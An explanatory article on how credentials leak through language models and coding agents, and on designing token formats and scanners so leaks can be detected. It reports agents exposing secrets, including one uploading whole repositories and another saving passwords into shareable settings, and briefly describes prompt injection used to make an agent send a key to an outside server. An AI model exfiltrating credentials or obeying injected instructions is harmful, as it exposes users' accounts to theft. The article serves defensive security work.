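# Designing Secrets and Sensitive Documents So That Leaks Through Language Models Can Be Detected

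## How secrets leak through language models and how a leak can be noticed

Programs gain access to other programs and services by presenting secrets, also called credentials, which are strings such as passwords, access tokens and API keys (an API is the interface that a service offers to other software). A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its training text, or the text it receives while in use, may contain secrets, and the model can then output them to people or programs that have no right to them. Confidential documents can leak in the same way, but a model can also reveal their content by paraphrasing it.

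Most API keys are bearer tokens. Nottingham defines these in *The "secret-token" URI Scheme*, an Internet Engineering Task Force specification, as tokens that any possessor can use in every way that any other possessor can. The bearer does not have to prove anything else, such as control of a separate cryptographic key. A service therefore cannot tell its customer from a thief by the token alone. Copying a token also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the owner.

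### From a public repository into a model's weights

Suppose a weather service called Skylark issues a customer the key `skylark_live_9fK2vQ7xTb41LmZ8cRw3Hy`. The prefix `skylark_live_` shows who issued the key and what type it is. The last 22 characters are random.

A developer pastes the key into a source file to get a forecast page working, then uploads the file to a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Nottingham, developers make this mistake because they do not realize that the key is in the code or do not realize what its disclosure means. Later a crawler copies the repository into a collection of training data. Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner, searched one such collection, The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public repositories built for training language models. Its report, *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*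 (2026), found that 543,699 different credentials from the snapshot still worked in July 2026, almost a year after the crawl closed. Half of them had been public for more than two years.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text in the collection more probable. If training makes a key's exact characters the most likely continuation of a line, the model can reproduce the key, even though the weights contain no list of keys. The key has then become a memorized secret. Another developer writing a similar program types the variable's name, and the model suggests Skylark's key.

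An early experiment on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot tested this last step. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning and decoy credentials, describes how researchers in Hong Kong took files containing credentials from GitHub, removed the credentials and asked the assistant to fill the gaps. From 900 prompts they obtained 2,702 strings that had the right pattern and looked random enough to be genuine. They found at least 200 of these on GitHub. The rest were unconfirmed, and some were probably hallucinated secrets, which a model invents in the format of a credential. The researchers did not try to log in with the keys, apart from some test keys meant for developers. The result is old and is weak evidence of how often current models do this, but it shows that a model can output secrets from its training data. Deleting a key from the repository would not prevent this, because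 the deletion does not change the model's weights.

### From a configuration file into a context window

Now suppose the developer never published the key, but kept it in a configuration file on a laptop. The forecasts stop working, and the developer asks a coding agent, a model that acts through software, to find out why. The agent reads the file by making a tool call, a structured request to a program. The key is now in the context window, the text the model works from, which includes instructions, files and tool results. The key can leak from there without the model being trained on it. The agent may quote the key in its answer, a log may record it, or another tool call may send it to an outside server. An attacker can try to cause that last kind of leak by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's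 wishes.

An agent can expose a credential without opening the file that contains it. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents, and ran the suspicious ones in isolation with mock credentials. They confirmed problems in 520 skills. Of the 1,371 vulnerabilities, 1,007 came from scripts that printed or logged a credential, usually because of leftover debugging code. Before agents, printed output mostly appeared on the developer's own screen. Agent frameworks feed it into the context window, so anyone who can question the agent can ask for the credential.

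A case from November 2026 shows how secrets can leak through a log. According to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), when someone asks Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to look into a database, the agent proposes a command that includes the password from the configuration. If the user approves it with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the whole command, password included, as a permission rule in a settings file in the project folder. Users then upload the folder. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that 1,379 of them were in the settings files themselves, in 1,122 of the 104,185 files that Apiiro examined. The others, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026),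 were in older versions of repositories, shared settings and saved conversations with agents. Apiiro did not test whether any of the credentials worked.

The two routes can connect, because a crawler collecting training data can pick up a key that has leaked from a context window into a public repository.

### How many secrets reach public code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the newest yearly count, reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian's yearly totals for 2021 to 2025 are 11, 14, 18, 21 and 29 million.

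GitHub's figures are not consistently smaller than those of GitGuardian, which sells scanners and so has an interest in large numbers. GitHub counted 39 million leaks for 2024, nearly twice GitGuardian's figure for the same year. But *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports GitHub's estimate that a new secret appears in publicly visible code about every two seconds, which comes to about 16 million a year. These totals depend heavily on which places and which types of string are counted, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

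Most of the increase seems to come from growth in the amount of code. Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, faster than the number of secrets in them. GitHub also found no trend over nine quarters in the share of uploads that contain a secret. Truffle Security does report a rising density, from 9.54 still-working credentials per million files last changed in 2022 to 11.62 per million files last changed in 2025. But owners have had longer to revoke the older credentials, so some rise would appear even if people's habits had stayed the same.

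It is harder to say whether AI assistance makes leaks more likely. In 2025, GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of the commits that named Claude Code as co-author, against 1.5% of all public commits. But the monthly rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the human rate. The yearly average of 3.2% is higher than the monthly peak of 3.1%, which is impossible if both count the same thing, so "twice the baseline" is at best a rough description of 2025, and it no longer held by the end of the year. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, which gave each one more room for a mistake. GitGuardian recognizes AI-assisted commits by their metadata, so it counted any whose metadata did not record the assistant in the baseline.

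GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Setup guides for popular tools often tell users to put keys in these files. Of the internal repositories that GitGuardian monitored, 32.2% held at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and 28% of incidents arose entirely outside code, in chat, ticket and document systems. An agent with access to a company's internal systems can read both the repositories and these other systems.

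### Noticing a leak by form, by value or by use

**By form.** The Skylark key looks like a credential, so a program can search for strings like it. Secret scanners search text using patterns, context, a trained classifier, or entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a string is. A scanner needs access to the text containing the key, but it doesn't need a copy of the key to compare against. GitHub can therefore check uploads from millions of users, and it designed its own tokens to be easy to recognize for the same reason.

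Pattern matching misses secrets that have no distinctive form, such as a database password, which can be any word, or a memo about a merger, which is ordinary prose. GitHub's push protection blocks uploads containing recognized secrets, but Truffle Security found that 51.8% of the working credentials in The Stack v3 had a form that its default setting lets through. Other keys are easy to recognize, but their form doesn't show whether they are secret. Google, for example, uses the same prefix for map keys that belong in public web pages and for keys that run up charges on its Gemini models. GitHub has announced a classifier that uses the surrounding code to find passwords with no pattern, and Pogorelec reports that the company expects it to more than double the number of secrets it can block.

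A secret's recognizable format is also easy to hide or remove. Chen and colleagues found a skill whose developer had written a secret in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse but that hides the original characters from a simple pattern search. Nottingham warns that users may remove an identifying marker to get past a check.

A defender can detect a leak **by value**, searching for an exact string they already hold, either the secret itself or a marker placed in a document. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes a security researcher who put a made-up API key and database password in a configuration file, then recorded the network traffic of xAI's coding agent Grok Build. Both strings appeared in the traffic unaltered, because the agent was uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage.

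A long random string is practically impossible to match by chance, unlike a password such as "sunshine". Each of the 22 random characters in the Skylark key is one of 62 letters and digits, which gives 22 × log₂ 62, or about 131 bits of entropy. A billion lines of 100 characters contain roughly 10¹¹ places where the string could begin. Even if all that text were random letters and digits, the probability of a match would be below 1 in 10²⁸.

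The method needs the text and a list of what to look for. It misses secrets that aren't on the list and copies that pass through unmonitored channels. It also misses strings that have been changed, unless the defender reverses the change before comparing. This is the main weakness for documents, because a model can summarize the merger memo correctly without repeating any marked sentence.

**By use.** The defender plants a decoy, such as a second Skylark key that no real program uses, and waits for someone to try it. The defender only has to monitor the service that receives the attempt. This works even if the key travelled encoded, in pieces or over a channel the defender cannot see, because a thief has to restore the key before using it.

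However, the alarm comes late, and only if someone tries to use the decoy. A thief who copies only the real key triggers no alert, and neither does one who keeps both for later. A competitor can also read the memo and act on it without triggering an alert, because reading requires no login. An alert proves that somebody had the decoy, but it doesn't show whether the real key beside it also leaked.

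### Recall and false positives

How well a detector works depends on its recall, which is the share of real secrets it finds, and on its false positives, which are harmless strings it reports as secrets. False positives are the bigger problem for detection by form, because secrets are so rare in the text that scanners have to search.

Suppose a rule wrongly flags 1 harmless line in 100,000. Across a billion lines, that gives 10,000 false alarms. If the same lines contain 1,000 real secrets and the rule finds 900 of them, its recall is 90%, but only 900 of its 10,900 alarms, about 8%, are genuine. The same error rate per file would produce about 585,000 false alarms across the some 58 billion files in The Stack v3, more than the number of working credentials Truffle Security found in the whole collection.

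Checksums and validity checks also help separate real secrets from false alarms. A checksum, a set of characters computed from the rest of the credential, lets a scanner discard nearly all chance matches without contacting the issuer. In a validity check, the scanner contacts the issuer to find out whether the credential still works. In its yearly count, GitGuardian accepts strings with a strong prefix or structure without further checks, but for patterns that often match harmless text, it counts a secret only after determining that the first occurrence was valid. This filter misses real secrets that match such patterns but have no validity check. GitGuardian estimates that no validity check exists for 46% of the critical secrets it finds.

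### Three meanings of "canary"

The word "canary", taken from the birds miners used to detect gas, now refers to several kinds of planted string. A training canary is an artificial secret that researchers put into training data to measure memorization. They might add a fake Skylark key to a few files, train the model, and then test how readily it completes the key from the first characters. A canary string is a unique marker in a document that lets people recognize copies of the document or models trained on it. It sends no alert, so somebody has to look for it.

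A honeytoken is a decoy credential or resource with no legitimate use, which raises an alert when someone uses it. Vendors also sell honeytokens as "canary tokens", and GitGuardian calls its free tool for creating them ggcanary. Training canaries and canary strings are detected by finding their value, while honeytokens are detected when someone uses them, but you can't tell from a planted string's name how it will be monitored. Sonar calls the planted key in the Grok Build case a canary, and the researcher caught the leak by finding the key's value in the traffic, without waiting for anyone to use it.

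## Choosing the format of a new credential

A scanner can find a key by its format only if the issuer made that format recognizable. The Skylark key, `skylark_live_9fK2vQ7xTb41LmZ8cRw3Hy`, has a prefix and 22 random characters. Its designers also chose a separator, an alphabet and a length, and left out a checksum. These choices are hard to reverse because customers keep using old keys for years after the format changes. GitHub redesigned its tokens in 2021 to make them easier for scanners to detect, and other issuers have since copied much of the design.

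### The prefix

Many of GitHub's old tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). SHA-1 hashes, which are fingerprints computed from data, have the same format. Git, the version-control program underlying GitHub, normally identifies each commit by such a hash, so a repository can contain thousands of harmless strings that look like tokens. GitHub said this made its scanning "inefficient or even inaccurate". A scanner had to either check every 40-character string with GitHub or consider only those near a word such as "token", which would miss unlabelled keys.

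GitHub's new tokens begin with `gh`, a letter for the type of token, and an underscore. `ghp_` marks a personal access token, which a user creates so that a script can act on their account. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates* (2021) lists four more prefixes, `gho_`, `ghu_`, `ghs_` and `ghr_`, for various tokens that applications hold. None of the characters in `ghp_` is a hexadecimal digit, so the prefix alone is enough to distinguish a token from a hexadecimal hash.

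GitHub predicted that the prefix would lower the false-positive rate to 0.5%, but did not define the rate. If it means the share of reports that are wrong, a scanner would raise one false alarm for every 199 genuine ones, compared with eleven false alarms for each genuine one in the earlier example of a billion lines. Random text almost never produces a `ghp_` token, so most of the remaining false alarms probably come from strings people typed on purpose, such as `ghp_` followed by filler in a tutorial.

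A prefix can also show how serious a leak is. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, switched to prefixes in 2026. According to its *Token formats*, it uses `cfk_` for keys with full access to a user's account and `cfut_` for tokens with only the permissions the user selected. The hosting company Vercel also gives each of its credential types a prefix, as its *Introducing new token formats and secret scanning* explains, and now automatically revokes keys that GitHub finds in public.

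Nobody allocates prefixes, so two companies can pick the same one. *Secrets Story* (2025), from Semgrep, another maker of secret scanners, lists several collisions. Stripe and Apideck both use `sk_live_`, while DeepSeek's keys and OpenAI's older ones both start with `sk-`. A scanner that guesses the wrong company may send it another company's working key to check whether the key is valid. Prefixes made of short, ordinary words can also match text that isn't a key. For example, the pattern for LaunchDarkly's keys, `api-` followed by an identifier, also matches part of a web address that contains `css-paint-api-`. OpenAI's newer keys still start with `sk-` but contain the fixed string `T3BlbkFJ`, which is "OpenAI" in Base64. Semgrep recommends that any issuer that wants to keep a common prefix include a fixed string like this in its keys.

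### The separator and the alphabet

GitHub chose the underscore partly so that users could copy a whole key by double-clicking it. In most programs, a double click on `this_random_text` selects all of it, but a double click on `this-random-text` selects only one word.

The Apache Software Foundation (ASF), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, has been designing its own token format. Its Tooling team checked which of the punctuation marks that web requests allow in such tokens still let a double-click select the whole token. According to ASF Tooling's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ*, the underscore does, but hyphens, full stops, tildes, plus signs and slashes all break the selection. The team suspects that this is also why GitHub builds the rest of the token from base62, the 62 letters and digits. Base64 needs two more characters, and at least one of them would break the selection.

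GitHub's other reason was that an underscore "is not a Base64 character", so encoded data could not produce a token by accident. This is true of standard Base64, which uses letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash, but not of the URL-safe variant often used in web links and login tokens, which replaces the plus sign and the slash with the hyphen and the underscore.

The mistake matters little in practice. In random URL-safe Base64, the four characters `ghp_` appear at any given position with probability 1 in 64⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. The next 36 characters must all be letters or digits, which happens with probability (62/64)³⁶, or 32%. A simple pattern would match about once in 53 million positions, or 19 times in a gigabyte, and the checksum would reject practically all of these matches.

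Leaving punctuation out of the random part has further advantages. Semgrep found that NVIDIA's keys can end in a hyphen, and that some scanners missed those that did because their rules expected a letter or digit at the end. Programs can also pass letters and digits along unchanged, whereas they may have to escape (rewrite) punctuation that has a special function. But base62 contains pairs that people confuse, such as capital O and zero, and converting a key to lower case destroys it.

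### The random body and the length

The security of a bearer token depends on its random part. Each base62 character carries log₂ 62, or about 5.954 bits of entropy, if a secure generator picks it independently and with equal probability. GitHub uses 30 of them, which gives 178.6 bits. The old tokens had 40 characters of 4 bits each, or 160 bits. GitHub therefore gained entropy while giving up ten random characters for the prefix and checksum:

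4 characters (prefix) + 30 (random) + 6 (checksum) = 40.

GitHub's tokens kept their old length, so they still fit in customers' databases, but GitHub told developers to prepare for tokens of up to 255 characters. In 2022 it introduced a second kind of personal token, which is 93 characters long, and in 2026 it changed its formats again.

npm, the registry for JavaScript packages that GitHub owns, adopted the format in September 2021, as GitHub's *npm has a new access token format* (2021) records. Its old tokens were UUIDs, 36-character identifiers that software uses for many harmless purposes. GitHub's *Announcing npm’s new access token format* puts the gain in entropy at 50 bits, from 128 to 178. The gain was in fact larger. A UUID is 128 bits long, but some of its bits are fixed, and even the fully random version has only 122 random bits.

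It is doubtful that anyone needs 178 bits. Random bits protect against guessing and against collisions, in which the issuer generates the same token twice. For *k* tokens with *n* random bits each, the probability of any collision is approximately

1 − e^(−k²/2ⁿ⁺¹).

GitHub reported creating up to 18,000 personal access tokens on a peak day. A century at that rate would produce about 660 million tokens, and if each had 128 random bits, the probability of any two matching would be below 1 in 10²⁰. ASF Tooling could not find a threat that 178 bits would stop and 130 would not. A longer token may not help if the random number generator is faulty, because the issuer has to repair the generator.

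The Skylark key's 131 bits are therefore enough. If Skylark had issued a million keys and an attacker could make a billion guesses a second, guessing one of the keys would take roughly 10¹⁷ years. The Apache draft requires slightly more than 160 bits, partly to stop programmers from using a UUID as the random part.

### The checksum

GitHub computes the last six characters of each token from the rest using CRC-32, a standard algorithm for catching transmission errors. CRC-32 turns any text into a number from 0 to 2³² − 1 (about 4.3 billion), and the largest of these numbers needs six digits in base62.

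ASF Tooling's *ASF standard for scannable secret tokens*, the foundation's first draft, works in the same way and includes test values. If the random part is 27 zeros, which it should never be in a real token, its CRC-32 is 2,171,015,356. In base62 this number has the digits 2, 22, 57, 22, 16 and 44. The draft writes these digits with 0 to 9, then A to Z, then a to z, so the checksum is `2MvMGi`. A scanner that finds a possible token repeats this calculation and discards the string if the last six characters don't match.

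A string with GitHub's prefix and length but otherwise random characters has a 1 in 62⁶ chance of passing the checksum test, or about 1 in 57 billion. This is because the scanner compares all six final characters, and only one ending is correct for any given 30 characters before it. CRC-32 has only 4.3 billion possible values, so 92% of the possible endings never occur in a genuine token. ASF Tooling considers this waste of space "sloppy design", though harmless.

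The calculation only applies to random strings, though a checksum also rejects nearly all keys that a language model has invented. A real token copied into a manual as an example still passes the checksum, and so does a token that the issuer revoked years ago. Issuers can avoid some of these false alarms by reserving recognizable test keys, as the Apache draft does by setting aside the name `sample` for documentation.

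The checksum is computed from the random part, so it adds no entropy. Someone who sees only the last six characters, for example on a settings page, learns up to 32 bits about the rest, which leaves at least 146 of GitHub's 178.6 bits unknown. A program can also use the checksum to catch copying errors when a user enters a key.

A checksum helps scanners only if they verify it. ASF Tooling had found no evidence that GitHub did so for other issuers' tokens, but Cloudflare reports that GitHub verifies the checksum of a suspected Cloudflare token before reporting it. *Securing non-human identities* (Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley) explains that Cloudflare's older tokens looked so generic that scanners had trouble identifying them. Cloudflare (2026) says that its own scanner can recognize a token that has a prefix and a checksum without needing the surrounding text. The company now uses the same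 patterns to scan language models' prompts and answers.

### Deliberate fakes

CRC-32 involves no secret, so anyone can compute a correct checksum for a made-up key. Such a key gives no access, because it is not in the issuer's database. But if somebody published a million of them, scanners would report them all, and the issuer would have to look up each one. ASF Tooling discusses two kinds of checksum that would prevent this.

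An HMAC is a checksum that only someone with a secret key can compute. It would stop outsiders from producing convincing fake tokens, but every scanner would need the key to check a token. So the issuer would have to share the key with many companies, and anyone who obtained it could produce fakes.

With a digital signature, the issuer signs each token with a private key, and anyone can verify it with a public one. ASF Tooling considers the length of such tokens "just about feasible" with elliptic-curve cryptography. Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, produces 64-byte signatures, which take up 86 base62 characters, compared with six for CRC-32. Quantum computers could eventually break such schemes. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, a US standard meant to resist quantum attacks, would need more than 3,200 characters. The issuer would also have to protect its private key for as long as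 it issues tokens, and scanners would need a trustworthy way to obtain the public key.

Even a valid signature would not show whether the token still works, so someone would have to ask the issuer anyway. ASF Tooling had not heard of anyone flooding scanners with fakes. A CRC is therefore the better choice for most issuers, together with ordinary protection against floods, such as accepting automated reports only from known partners.

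### A marker for all issuers

GitHub's method needs a separate rule for each issuer. Nottingham's specification, published in January 2021, instead has every issuer put the same marker, `secret-token:`, in front of each token. A code-hosting site could then refuse any upload that contains the marker, without needing a list of issuers.

The specification requires no checksum and no minimum entropy. Its grammar allows a single-character token, though Nottingham advises against using one. A scanner therefore can't distinguish a genuine secret from an example in a manual. The marker doesn't name the issuer either, so someone who finds a token may not know whom to tell.

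Users might also strip the marker from a token before storing it, so that scanners miss it. The service accepts only the complete string, but a program can restore the marker just before logging in. Users can do the same with the `ghp_` prefix, and no format can prevent this.

ASF Tooling rejected the scheme because its tokens contain a colon, which the web's general syntax for login tokens does not allow, so some software may refuse them. When the specification was published, its entry for applications using the scheme was "none yet".

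### Apache's drafts

*ASF standard for scannable secret tokens* (Fisher, 2025), which ASF Tooling first drafted in November 2025, stays close to GitHub's format so that existing scanners can handle it. A token consists of `asf_`, a short name for the application, 27 random characters and a CRC-32 checksum. The FAQ discusses what the ASF could improve if it gave up compatibility with GitHub.

One candidate is Bech32, a format for Bitcoin addresses. Its alphabet has 32 characters, chosen to look as different from one another as possible. Each carries 5 bits, so 26 random characters give 130 bits. The 30-bit checksum takes six more characters. It always detects errors that affect up to four characters in a string of normal length. A random string has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of passing, or about 1 in a billion. That is worse than GitHub's 1 in 57 billion, but the difference hardly matters once searching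 for a prefix has excluded most of the harmless text.

The FAQ also suggests replacing invented prefixes with reversed domain names, such as `org_apache`. Domain owners already have exclusive use of their names, so issuers would need no new registry to avoid collisions. A finder could also turn the name into the address of a web page with instructions for reporting the leak. However, these prefixes can make tokens long. A Bech32-style token with the prefix `org_apache_releases` has 53 characters.

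In April 2026 the team published a different design (Palmer, *Add the Noisy Secrets draft specification*, 2026). The 6 May version of ASF Tooling's *Noisy Secrets* (2026) makes the domain name optional. A token for example.org starts with `secret_e_org_example_`, where the `e` after `secret_` encodes the length of the domain part. After this prefix, the token has 32 random characters and an eight-character checksum. The checksum uses a Reed–Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code also found in QR codes. It covers both the domain name and the random part, while the checksum in the first draft covers only the random part.

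| Format | Random part | Checksum | Chance that a random ending passes | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2021 | 30 characters, 178.6 bits | 6 characters | 1 in 57 billion | 40 |
| Apache, first draft | 27 characters, 160.8 bits | 6 characters | 1 in 57 billion | 41 to 44 |
| Bech32-style proposal | 26 characters, 130 bits | 6 characters | 1 in 1.07 billion | 53 with `org_apache_releases` |
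| Noisy Secrets | 32 characters, 160 bits | 8 characters | 1 in 3.5 trillion | 49, or 51 to 80 with a domain |

Noisy Secrets also has weaknesses. Its tokens begin with `secret_`, which Notion and ConvertAPI already use, so scanners that follow the specification should look for a longer prefix, such as `secret_2_` for tokens without a domain. The domain in a token is only a hint about the issuer, because anyone can put any domain in a fake token, and an issuer may let its domain expire. The specification also doesn't cover detecting tokens that have been truncated, split across lines or otherwise transformed.

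The specification is still a draft. According to an automated note in ASF Tooling's issue tracker, the foundation's release platform already issues tokens in this format, but the team apparently still had to register the pattern with GitHub's scanning program. According to another automated note from ASF Tooling, the team had yet to incorporate some security feedback.

### Why there is still no common standard

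Without a standard, every issuer has to make arrangements with every scanner. *The Need for Standardized Secret Scanning* pointed out in 2022 that the number of arrangements grows with the number of issuers multiplied by the number of places where secrets can leak. Only about 100 issuers had joined GitHub's program by then.

Microsoft's *Common annotated security keys* (2024) proposes a shared format in which every key contains the string `JQQJ`, which Microsoft found to be rare in source code, and a second fixed string that identifies the issuer. One search rule could then find the keys of all participating companies. Each key also includes the month and year of its creation and 52 random characters, or about 310 bits, far more than needed to prevent guessing or collisions. Because false alarms are so unlikely, Microsoft already blocks its employees from saving its recognizable keys in source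 code.

The newest proposal is the Open Revocable Key Standard, which Honea published in September in *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026). According to OffSeq's summary, also titled *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026), the standard would build the issuer's identity into the key and let anyone who holds a leaked key disable it. None of these proposals has become a universal standard. ASF Tooling thinks designing one would probably take a committee of specialists, in part because automatic reporting would invite many false reports.

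Unkey, which generates API keys for its customers' services, used a constant prefix only for its own administrative keys, so no single pattern could find the rest. Unkey's *API key plaintext format* proposes one format for all new keys, with a version character so that a scanner can tell later versions apart.

### A recognizable key also helps a thief

An attacker can run the same scanner as a defender. In September 2025, malicious code spread through npm packages and searched victims' systems for credentials. It downloaded Truffle Security's scanner TruffleHog, collected the secrets it found and tried to check whether they worked, according to Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025). Such a program can use a credential's prefix to identify which service to try and its checksum to skip invented keys.

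A prefix that identifies the service can help a thief, but usually only a little, because a thief who has copied a configuration file can often learn from the variable names what each key opens. ASF Tooling makes the same point about domain names in tokens, though it suggests that cautious issuers use a domain that doesn't identify the service, or none at all. The prefix helps a thief more when a key appears on its own, for example in a language model's answer, where it may be the only clue to what the key opens. However, a filter that checks the model's answers relies on the same prefix.

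### Choices for an issuer

Skylark could keep its prefix and its 22 random characters and add a six-character CRC-32 checksum, making the new key 41 characters long. Old keys would remain hard to verify until customers replaced them, so Skylark should publish both formats for scanners and ask customers to replace their old keys.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive prefix with issuer and key type | Separates keys from hashes and shows whom to tell and how serious the leak is | A few characters; shows a thief where to use the key; users can strip it |
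| Marker shared by all issuers | One rule finds every participating issuer's keys | Useful only if many issuers adopt it; needs a second marker to identify the issuer |
| Domain name in the key | Unique without a new registry; shows where to report a leak | Up to about 30 characters; leads thieves to the service; anyone can insert a false domain |
| Underscore as separator | A double click selects the whole key | Also occurs in URL-safe Base64, which causes rare chance matches |
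| Base62 alphabet | Compact; works almost everywhere without escaping | Easily confused characters; upper and lower case must survive copying |
| 32-character alphabet | Easier to read and copy by hand | Random part about a fifth longer for the same entropy |
| About 130 random bits | Enough against guessing and collisions | Leaves room for programmers to substitute a weaker UUID |
| CRC checksum | Rejects random lookalikes and typing errors without contacting the issuer | Six characters; anyone can produce fakes that pass; helps thieves discard invented keys |
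| Digital signature | Outsiders cannot produce fakes that pass | 86 characters or more; a private key to protect; a new design if quantum computers break the scheme |
| Reserved test keys | Manuals and software tests need no real keys | Scanners must know which keys to ignore |
| Exact, published format | Scanners can use precise rules | Thieves can use them too; each change needs new rules while old keys still work |

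## Scanning code for secrets and testing the scanner's rules

A recognizable format helps only if scanners have rules that find it. Most scanners first use a quick, permissive test to pick out candidates, then run further tests to discard the harmless ones. Two lines in a configuration file illustrate these stages. One contains a Skylark key in the new format, `skylark_live_9fK2vQ7xTb41LmZ8cRw3Hy` followed by a six-character checksum. The other is `db_password = "sunshine2026"`.

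### The stages of a scan

The scanner first compares the text with patterns called regular expressions. The pattern `skylark_live_[0-9A-Za-z]{28}` matches the fixed prefix followed by exactly 28 letters or digits, so it finds the Skylark key. No pattern describes passwords in general, so the scanner has to look for a word such as "password" next to an assigned value and accept almost anything as the value. Rice, who created the widely used scanner Gitleaks, gives its generic rule in *Rare Not Random*. The value must be 10 to 150 characters long and contain only letters, digits, underscores, full stops, equals signs and hyphens. The rule accepts "sunshine2026" but rejects "sunshine" because it is too short, and "U@kkf8fo!!", a much better password, because it contains other punctuation. Allowing more punctuation would make the rule match email and web addresses.

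The second test is entropy. A scanner can't know how a string came about, so it estimates the unpredictability from the characters in the string itself:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that the *i*-th distinct character takes up. The 22 random characters of the Skylark key are all different, so the key scores log₂ 22, or 4.46 bits per character. "sunshine2026" repeats three of its characters and scores 3.08. Gitleaks uses a cutoff of 3.5 for generic secrets, so it drops this password. A string of *n* characters can score at most log₂ *n*, so no password shorter than 12 characters can pass, however random it is.

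Lowering the cutoff would keep the password, along with a lot of harmless text. The scanner would then depend on the third stage, which examines the surrounding context. This can include the variable's name, the file type, and signs that the value is a placeholder. Gitleaks ignores some files that are known to be safe, such as `go.sum`, which lists hashes of software packages. It also discards candidates that contain common English words, so it would probably discard "sunshine2026" too. The scanner can recognize the Skylark key with little context. For the password, the name `db_password` is nearly all the evidence, and the same line could appear in a tutorial.

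The next stage tests the checksum, which only the key has, and can catch convincing imitations. For example, a rule published by Semgrep for GitHub tokens includes the test string `ghp_emmtytndiqky5a98w0s98w36vfhiz6f7ed4c`, which has the right prefix, the right length and an entropy of 4.7 bits per character. But its last six characters cannot be a CRC-32 value, because the largest such value starts with a `4` in base62 and this ending starts with an `f`.

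When one rule rejects a string, another can still report it. GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.169* (2026) made its scanner reject GitHub tokens that fail "format validation", which presumably includes the checksum. But such tokens still look random, so a generic detector can report them. One day later, *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.169.1* (2026) stopped GitGuardian's generic detectors from doing so.

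### Blocking a secret before publication

The last stage is to act on the result. In Git, a developer first saves a commit on their own computer and later pushes it, which uploads it to a shared repository. Deleting a secret in a later commit doesn't remove it from the earlier one, so the best time to stop a secret is before the first commit. QDash's *Credential Scanning* describes a typical arrangement in one software project. A small program called a hook runs the scanner Betterleaks on the files a developer is about to commit. After the upload, TruffleHog searches the project's history on a server and reports only secrets that it has confirmed with the issuer. In a public repository, this second scan can limit the damage but comes too late to prevent the leak.

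Hooks run on developers' own computers, and developers may skip them or not install them. GitHub's push protection runs on GitHub's servers and blocks uploads there. Blocking an upload because of a false alarm interrupts somebody's work, so blocking rules have to be more precise than rules that only send a warning. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) was still keeping its new detectors for four companies' credentials in an "observation mode" until it had validated them. Rules for detecting passwords are much harder to make precise enough for blocking.

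Even a perfect scan of the repository misses secrets that enter the program later. For example, a build system may insert a key into a web page, so every visitor receives the key even though no developer committed it. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) examined about 2,000 web applications and found working credentials in the code that 113 of them sent to browsers. Gorijala ran nine scanners on this code, which contained 194 known secrets. The best scanner that only reads files found 36.6% of them. The best one that also analyzes what happens when the page runs found 77.8%, but this was Gorijala's own tool. One reason for the gap was encrypted configuration, where the secret appears only after the page decrypts it with a key stored alongside. The applications all belonged to one organization that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the percentages may be quite different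 elsewhere.

### Classifiers for secrets with no format

Rice has replaced the entropy test with a measure based on tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for language models. A tokenizer keeps common words whole but breaks up unfamiliar strings. "password" is one token, while the 24 characters of `ghp_xK7mP9qL2wR5nT3vJ8fY` become 22 tokens. Betterleaks, Rice's successor to Gitleaks, divides a string's length by its number of tokens and normally keeps strings that score below 2.5 as possible secrets.

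Rice compared the two filters on CredData, a public collection of labelled strings from real repositories. The entropy filter kept 70.4% of the real secrets, but only 21.1% of the strings it kept were real secrets. The new filter kept 98.6% of the real secrets, and 57.3% of the strings it kept were real. Rice chose the cutoff after looking at the same data, so the new filter's advantage may be smaller on other code. The new filter catches "mcjrx4", a password too short for the entropy test, but misses "password123" and passphrases made of ordinary words.

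In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) used a language model to decide which candidate strings were real secrets. Their data came from SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 strings that 761 patterns had matched in 818 public GitHub repositories. SecretBench's makers had checked the strings by hand and labelled 15,084 as real secrets. The model received each string with a 200-character window of surrounding code. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, performed best after fine-tuning (further training) on 24,000 of the examples.

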